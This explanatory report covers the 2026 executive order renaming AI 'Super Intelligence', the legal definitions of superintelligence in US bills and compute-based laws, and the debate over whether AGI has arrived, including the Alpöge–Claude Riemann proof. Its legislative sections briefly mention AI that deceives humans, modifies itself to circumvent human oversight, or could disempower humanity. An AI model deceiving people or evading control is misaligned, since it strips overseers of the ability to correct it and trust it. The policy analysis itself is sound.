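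Trump ran several polls about what to call AI on his social network, Truth Social. Walker reports that "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. In another, "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order that followed cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order doesn't change statutes, existing regulations, earlier presidential actions, contracts, grants or other documents that agencies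 have already issued. A president can't reword a statute by executive order because only Congress can change it.

Six technology executives also signed the copy that Trump posted online, Stanciuc reports. They included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had announced "the AGI era" earlier that month, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had avoided both "AGI" and "superintelligence" in his essay on powerful AI.

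The White House justified the change in a fact sheet by saying that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. In the order, it added that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This second claim is historically wrong, because McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured in 1955 that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and no existing system has gone beyond that.

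The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and recommend whether Congress should change the existing definition of AI. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the order's provisional definition and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may have met the deadline, since he had to submit a draft but not necessarily publish it.

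Wiley's lawyers expected the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He spoke about economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation. Those themes suggest what the administration wants from the technology, but they don't establish how capable a system must be for the term to apply.

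### What the new name covers

Until Congress adopts another definition, "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing US law. That definition, in section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research. It covers any "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It also describes such systems as taking in information about their surroundings, automatically turning it into a model and using the model to work out options.

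A very simple program can fit that description. Suppose a national park had 400,000 visitors one year, 420,000 the next and 440,000 the year after. A program fits a straight line to these figures and predicts 460,000 for the coming year, which most people could work out in their heads. The managers use the prediction to decide how many seasonal staff to hire. People chose the objective, the machine made a model and a prediction, and the prediction affects the real world. The program arguably counts as AI under the statute and therefore as Super Intelligence under the order.

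The definition doesn't require any level of performance or compare systems with people, so a spam filter that is wrong half the time qualifies, as does GPT-6 Astra. This breadth is useful in a law about coordinating research, since Congress presumably didn't want agencies to lose track of a project because its results were still poor. But the name causes trouble because it implies a high level of ability, which the definition doesn't require.

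The order is also inconsistent about this. Its opening argument is based on the abilities of "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones, but its definition applies the name to every system that the old name covered. Bostrom's superintelligence, which far outperforms people in virtually every field, would be a tiny part of that category.

Because the order borrows the old definition, it does not change anyone's legal duties. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* stresses that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. The order is therefore not an official finding that machines have surpassed people.

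### The dispute over the name

Trump has a point about the word "artificial", which can mean man-made, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers. Some participants at the Dartmouth workshop disliked the name too. But this is a reason to drop "artificial", not to choose "super". "Machine intelligence" would also avoid suggesting that the intelligence is fake, and it makes no claim about how intelligent the machine is.

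Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the new name to Giella as recognition that the industry is moving from specialised programs towards more versatile ones. But he defined superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field". By that definition, nearly everything that agencies must now call Super Intelligence isn't superintelligent. His defence works only if the name describes where the technology is heading, which makes it a poor label for a current tool such as a park's visitor forecast.

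The most common objection is that the word already had a meaning. Walker pointed this out on the day of the speech and could not determine whether Trump meant to refer to the existing idea. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same complaint a day later. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the term for a model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". His use is much closer to researchers' use, though he didn't say what that bar was.

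California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on 30 September with his own order, under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

Giella found that federal agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but then uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has said it is updating its communications.

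For companies, the problem is mostly paperwork. Dickey's note *AI by any other name* (2026) warns privacy lawyers that they will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all. Suppose a hospital's contract requires a supplier to disclose any use of "AI", and a federal agency then issues guidance on "SI" (super intelligence). The two terms currently have the same federal legal scope. If Congress later defined "super intelligence" more narrowly, the guidance might cover less than the contract, even though neither document had changed.

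### What people who want a ban mean by the word

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

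This is recognisably Bostrom's idea, and like his definition it leaves open whether the AI must outperform each person separately or everyone working together. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. A petition can be this vague because its purpose is to show how many people support a general aim. The same institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This was more concrete in that it compared new models with a named product instead of with people, but the letter gave no measure of "powerful".

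A bill needs more exact wording, because someone may have to enforce it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* exactly a year before Trump signed his order. To count as "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

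- It can let a device or program work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can give a device or program the potential to change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The second condition is weaker than its title suggests. A machine that only matched people at most tasks would satisfy it, and most researchers would call such a machine AGI. The third condition is hard for a system to fail because it includes the words "potentially" and "could plausibly". A developer would have to show that its system could not even plausibly escape control by changing itself, and nobody knows how to prove that for a large language model that can write code. Distinguishing superintelligence from a very good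 chatbot therefore depends largely on the first condition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter proposal on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, classes an AI as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it has, or can easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

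Press accounts made the first test sound more demanding. The Associated Press reporter Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also wrote "exceeds". Both left out the word "match", which extends the ban from superintelligence to human-level AI. Because "a broad range" is less than "most", a prosecutor might argue that the bill covers models already on sale. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he evidently doesn't read it that broadly. But the penalties run up to 20 years in prison, so developers would want more than his assurance.

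The second test doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. Like the term "takeover-capable AI", it refers to what the bill's supporters fear, but a regulator can't directly check whether a system meets it, because only a disaster would be conclusive evidence.

| Text | Compared with people, the AI must | Across | Further condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | – | Any task | None | Agencies use the name |
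| Sanders and Casar | Match or exceed them | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | None, and the ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself | Prohibition |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Match or exceed them | "Most" domains or tasks | Long autonomous work and potential self-modification | Government study |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all of them | "Essentially all" cognitive tasks | None | Prohibition until there is consensus and public support |

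A machine as good as people at most mental work, but no better, would meet the first test of the Sanders and Casar bill and fall outside the statement's definition. Two people who both say they want to "ban superintelligence" could therefore disagree about whether to ban it.

Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

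Trump's renaming makes this debate harder to follow. Someone who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence, and that the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence", could reasonably conclude that the ban would cover all AI, even spam filters. The two spellings sound identical. The confusion would matter less in court, because both bills define their own term, "artificial superintelligence", and a judge would apply that definition whatever agencies put on their websites. Critics are right that the order makes a useful word unavailable for public discussion, but it has had little effect on the law so far.

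### Why most AI laws count computation instead

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to apply even with a better definition, because nobody can test a system's abilities before it exists. By the time a machine passes a test for superintelligence, it may be too late to prohibit its development. Lawmakers therefore look for something they can observe earlier.

Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Testers can check for each ability separately. But language models can already deceive people, so the deception item could cover many systems unless the bill specified how much deception counts and under what conditions.

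The more usual choice is the amount of computation used in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses it for nearly all its requirements. The bill's definition of superintelligence only guides a federal testing programme, which would assess whether AI systems might reach that level and propose responses, possibly including nationalisation. The duties fall on developers of "advanced" AI, defined as any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of "advanced", but Congress would have to approve it.

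An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. To predict a token, a model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much work again. That gives about six operations per weight per token:

Training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

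The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" as a legal category. It regulates "general-purpose" models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds, so it can be subject to the EU's stricter duties but not to California's rules for frontier models.

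Both laws combine computation with other features that officials can check. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the stricter group based on factors such as its size, benchmark results and number of business users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It describes the harm it aims to prevent as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

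A developer can estimate the amount of training computation before training starts, and two engineers with the same records will get nearly the same figure. No definition of general intelligence produces that much agreement. But the danger depends on what a model can do, which training computation doesn't directly measure.

The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't always match its abilities. OpenAI's o3 did better on the first ARC puzzles when it used more computation while answering, none of which counts as training. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for training. If training became twice as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations could be matched three years later with only 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. A company could also use 10²⁶ operations to train a bad model and still have to comply.

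A single computing threshold can also miss dangerous specialised models. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold implied that a narrow system could be dangerous with a thousandth of the computation. By the same reasoning, no single figure can mark the point where AI in general becomes dangerous, let alone superintelligent. Lawmakers can update the figures, and SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

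The US government has also tried measuring ability directly. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for developers of frontier models. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, several agencies will develop a secret benchmark to decide what counts as a frontier model, and the National Security Agency will run it on new systems. Developers in the scheme can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models for the test, a problem that weakened the early ARC results. But outsiders can't repeat a secret test, and developers who disagree with a result have no published standard to cite.

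## By which definitions has AGI arrived?

Lawmakers who rely on measures of computation don't have to decide whether AGI already exists, but researchers have argued about it since 2023. The strongest public models of late 2026 meet some definitions of AGI but not others, and for at least one definition there isn't enough evidence to tell.

### The argument from breadth

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, argues that the chatbots of that year were already AGI, although they invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. It considers them general because they covered any topic people had written about online, did many kinds of task, could work with images and sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could learn new tasks from a prompt. The paper compares them with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by modern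 standards but is recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their argument that AGI has arrived mostly on chatbots' ability to learn from a prompt. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned, even if there are several, while a chatbot can attempt anything a user can describe. They therefore require a general system to be competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured.

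That standard leaves out physical work and anything whose quality people can't measure. "Competence" was also a generous description of chatbots in 2023. Morris and colleagues rated the same chatbots "Emerging", one level below "Competent", partly because the chatbots were unreliable at mathematics and facts. The two groups mostly agreed about the range of tasks the chatbots could do but disagreed about how well they did them.

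Marcus (2023) answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* by recalling past overconfidence, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer. The comparison doesn't show that they were wrong, because Minsky was making a forecast, while they were classifying systems that anyone could try.

The 2023 essay sorts objections into two kinds. Some critics insist that an AGI must be built in a particular way, for instance with explicit symbols and rules of logic, however well it does on tests. Others predict that a method won't work, and they are proved wrong if a machine built with that method passes a good test. Chollet's objection fits neither kind, because he disputes what should be measured and wants to measure how efficiently a machine learns.

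### The case in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a more detailed case in *Nature* in February 2026. They used a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the mental tasks a person can. The system doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, think as people do or surpass them, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university.

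The San Diego group set out three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The group argued that models had reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

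The group then answered the usual objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, quotes several of the answers. Readers of the post raised most of the difficulties in the last column.

| Objection | The group's answer | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech | The group defines AGI by what people can do, and some of that involves movement |
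| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks could still be intelligent | General intelligence may include forming new goals in new situations |
| Models make things up | People have false memories | Human experts can often say where they are likely to be wrong |
| Models don't represent the world | They only need to predict what would happen if things were different | In John Searle's thought experiment, a person following rules answers questions in Chinese without understanding them |
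| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | The two may not be equally quick to learn a new game |

The group's answer about bodies works as a claim about intelligence but fits poorly with its own definition. Its answer about data works for any definition based on present skill but not for any based on learning. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the group slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Other people have attached stricter standards to "AGI", even though the two phrases look interchangeable.

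Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, rejected judging intelligence by behaviour. He argued that a big enough table of stored answers could handle any typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He added that we credit people with intelligence partly because we know they are people, and that how a machine came to produce its answers is relevant evidence too. Maudlin is right that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. But when a language model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, it can't be looking up a stored answer.

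In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and models are not comparable black boxes. We have no rival explanation for human thought, but we know that engineers trained models to predict tokens, and Vannacci considers that enough to explain what models do. By this argument, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. No machine could pass that test, since every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. Knowing that a model learned to predict tokens also doesn't explain how it solved a particular problem, and Bergen says researchers "do not understand why we were successful".

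Eryk Salvaggio's reply in Tech Policy Press, *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes intelligence as an inner state that makes it possible to raise and resolve doubts. Under that definition, no list of achievements could settle whether AGI has arrived.

The reply with the most evidence is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a letter to *Nature* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident verdicts. A benchmark that recorded only the ratings would have missed this difference, which is a good reason to test models in unfamiliar and uncertain conditions, as version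 3 of ARC-AGI later did in a small way.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also find it hard to reconcile general intelligence with evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful economic returns from AI. But firms take a long time to reorganise around any new technology, so small early gains would be unsurprising whether or not the models were general.

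Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", has tried Astra. He told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is nearly a concession, because a machine that does a researcher's tasks as well as the researcher, and faster, is at least at human level on them. The lack of creativity is the more serious objection. Two months later, a mathematician had reason to think a different model was creative.

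### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes below any given number stays close to its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four further checks found no errors.

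Alpöge set the direction of the work, according to his statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was trying to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and he guided the work to a setting where they might also work on the real one.

The proof derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used on a version of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. In its simplest form, the method counts points by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. For example, (x − 1)² has a double zero at 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there are at most ten points.

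Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The toy problem led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link imitating a repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he gives this suggestion as one of dozens of moments that amazed him.

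*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier 2026) credits Claude with the idea of the chain as well. But Alpöge says the toy problem "led us" to it, so the statement credits Claude only with the length. Alpöge and Claude wrote the Lean version together. Since Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of the argument, Claude must have worked out much of the detail.

According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of its staff asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis in August, without that guidance. Claude failed, although it improved a known bound on how many of the zeros lie on the line. This suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but other things changed in the next three months. For example, OpenAI announced a related result on 6 October, which is where Alpöge's timeline starts.

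Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that if AGI had arrived, no human would have needed to guide the process. That standard is too high, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and a machine that needs an expert's help to prove it could still match an ordinary person at everything.

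Marcus's other, stronger argument is that Lean can check any proposed step, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and keep the ones that pass, while medicine and business have no comparable checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, but finds that alarming because "make AI better at making AI" may be one of those things. The two disagree mainly about how much of the world can be tested this way. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

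Other results needed less human help. In September an internal OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous questions in mathematics, about the equations for moving fluids. By the company's account, about 10,000 agents working at once reached a solution in 88 hours, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether his and Alpöge's private work informed the result, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies all the allegations. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results. Williams puts the number at 706, while *Quanta Magazine* counts 377 and says most came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

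Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics. The year's results reasonably support this view for proving theorems that someone has already stated. But mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and explain the answers to each other, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof when it came out.

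### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest public models of late 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Competence at nearly any measurable task that people can do in words | GPT-6 Astra won unfamiliar games without instructions (September 2026) | Met |
| A well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in ten mental abilities, including long-term memory | GPT-5 scored 57% (October 2025), with no published score for newer models | Not met |
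| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Outperforming people at most paid work | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index (November 2026) | Not met |
| Efficient learning (ARC Prize) | Learning every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on version 3 of ARC-AGI with its reasoning kept, and 70.3% without (December 2026) | Cannot be decided |
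| Superintelligence in one field | Far outperforming everyone at one kind of work | Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Met |
| Superintelligence in all fields | Far outperforming people at virtually everything | The same 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index (November 2026) | Not met |

Some of these verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the definition. A model that can't store new memories can score at most 90% on the test for a well-educated adult, but anyone who counts saved notes as memory would have to retest the newest models before giving a verdict.

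The Charter's definition includes physical work, and even on remote projects the best score is below half. If "work" meant only computer work, the evidence would conflict. The best model had passed parity with professionals on GDPval's office tasks by February, but freelancers were still ahead on the Remote Labor Index in November.

Some definitions of AGI require efficient learning. The finished model learns new games in fewer moves than people, but games are a small part of what people can learn. If the whole training process counts as the learner, AGI clearly hasn't arrived by these definitions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more broadly that rising benchmark scores can't show that a model has general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover all of its requirements.

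Superintelligence in one field was the easiest standard to judge, since chess engines met it long ago. The year's results extend that verdict to mathematics, a field that people respect far more than chess. The Riemann proof wouldn't establish this alone, because a human guided Claude, but together with OpenAI's less guided results it makes a strong case. The proof is also a good candidate for revolutionary discovery, the San Diego group's third tier of evidence.

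The proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves most of the other verdicts unchanged. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so such a proof would not have raised its overall score of 57%. A single impressive result doesn't raise a system's level on DeepMind's grid either. Very few people are paid to prove famous conjectures, so the proof barely changes the share of paid work that machines can do. It also doesn't show that Claude learns from few examples, because Claude had already trained on a vast amount of text, including mathematics.

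### Why nobody can name the date

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered one explanation in June 2026, comparing progress towards AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. Someone leaving New York can head for "the Bay Area" without choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, because the route is the same for most of the way. The destination becomes too vague only as the driver gets near. Similarly, the differences between Gubrud's, Goertzel's and Legg's definitions of AGI mattered little in practice in 2007, because no machine was close to meeting any of them.

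Arguments over whether AGI has arrived have grown fiercer as machines have improved. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think it had arrived by 2023, while researchers surveyed that year gave 2116, on average, as the date by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every job. Even if that forecast is decades too late, a model could meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition long before machines can do every job.

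Narayanan and Kapoor give a different explanation in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which changed the world almost immediately. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects as quick, because they think no level of ability has special significance and businesses will take decades to adopt whatever the machines can do. If AGI has no sudden effects, nobody can use its effects to settle when it arrived.

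They see a flaw in each of the three ways people define AGI:

- Definitions based on effects, such as OpenAI's, describe the world as much as the machine, so nobody can check them in a laboratory.
- Definitions based on inner workings require something that researchers can't observe well.
- Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build models that do well on the tests without being useful.

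Events since then mostly fit their account. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, his statement triggered no provisions in OpenAI's contracts. Marcus noted that even the Riemann proof barely changed Anthropic's share price, though two days of trading is weak evidence about long-term effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception. They want early warning if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, because progress might then speed up abruptly. But they point out that a machine could qualify as AGI without this ability, or have it without qualifying as AGI, so a declaration of AGI would be an unreliable warning. Similarly, Yoshua Bengio said in February 2026 that AI might already have dangerous capabilities while remaining weak elsewhere, and called for careful evaluation, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026).

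### Who moved the goal?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, and that AI companies are now trying to erase it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest that some sceptics resist the label because they favour rival theories, want people to remain special or worry about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have "enormous incentives" to declare AGI. These suspicions may all be correct, but they don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

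A fairer test is whether someone stated the requirement before seeing the result. Marcus does fairly well by this test, because he and Miles Brundage published their ten tasks in advance, and he had predicted in 2024 that AI would advance fastest where a computer can check the answers. His complaint that a real AGI wouldn't have needed Alpöge does worse, because it adds a condition that few human mathematicians could meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI proofs as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques. Anyone who says the same about the Riemann proof should first explain what a machine would have to do for its mathematics to count as new.

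Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of lowering the goal by replacing flexible competence in many environments with benchmark scores or economic value. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode, had already called the case made by Agüera y Arcas a maze of "moving goalposts". But there was never a single original goal. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was already largely about the jobs machines could do. The economic standard is also not obviously easier, since current models fail it and pass the test of breadth. The San Diego group complains instead that industry leaders set the goal too high, by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of a person.

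Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used a definition of AGI that is easy to meet, but they stated it openly, and Agüera y Arcas still defends it. The charge of lowering the standard applies better to OpenAI, because Brockman announced the AGI era without requiring Astra to meet the Charter's definition.
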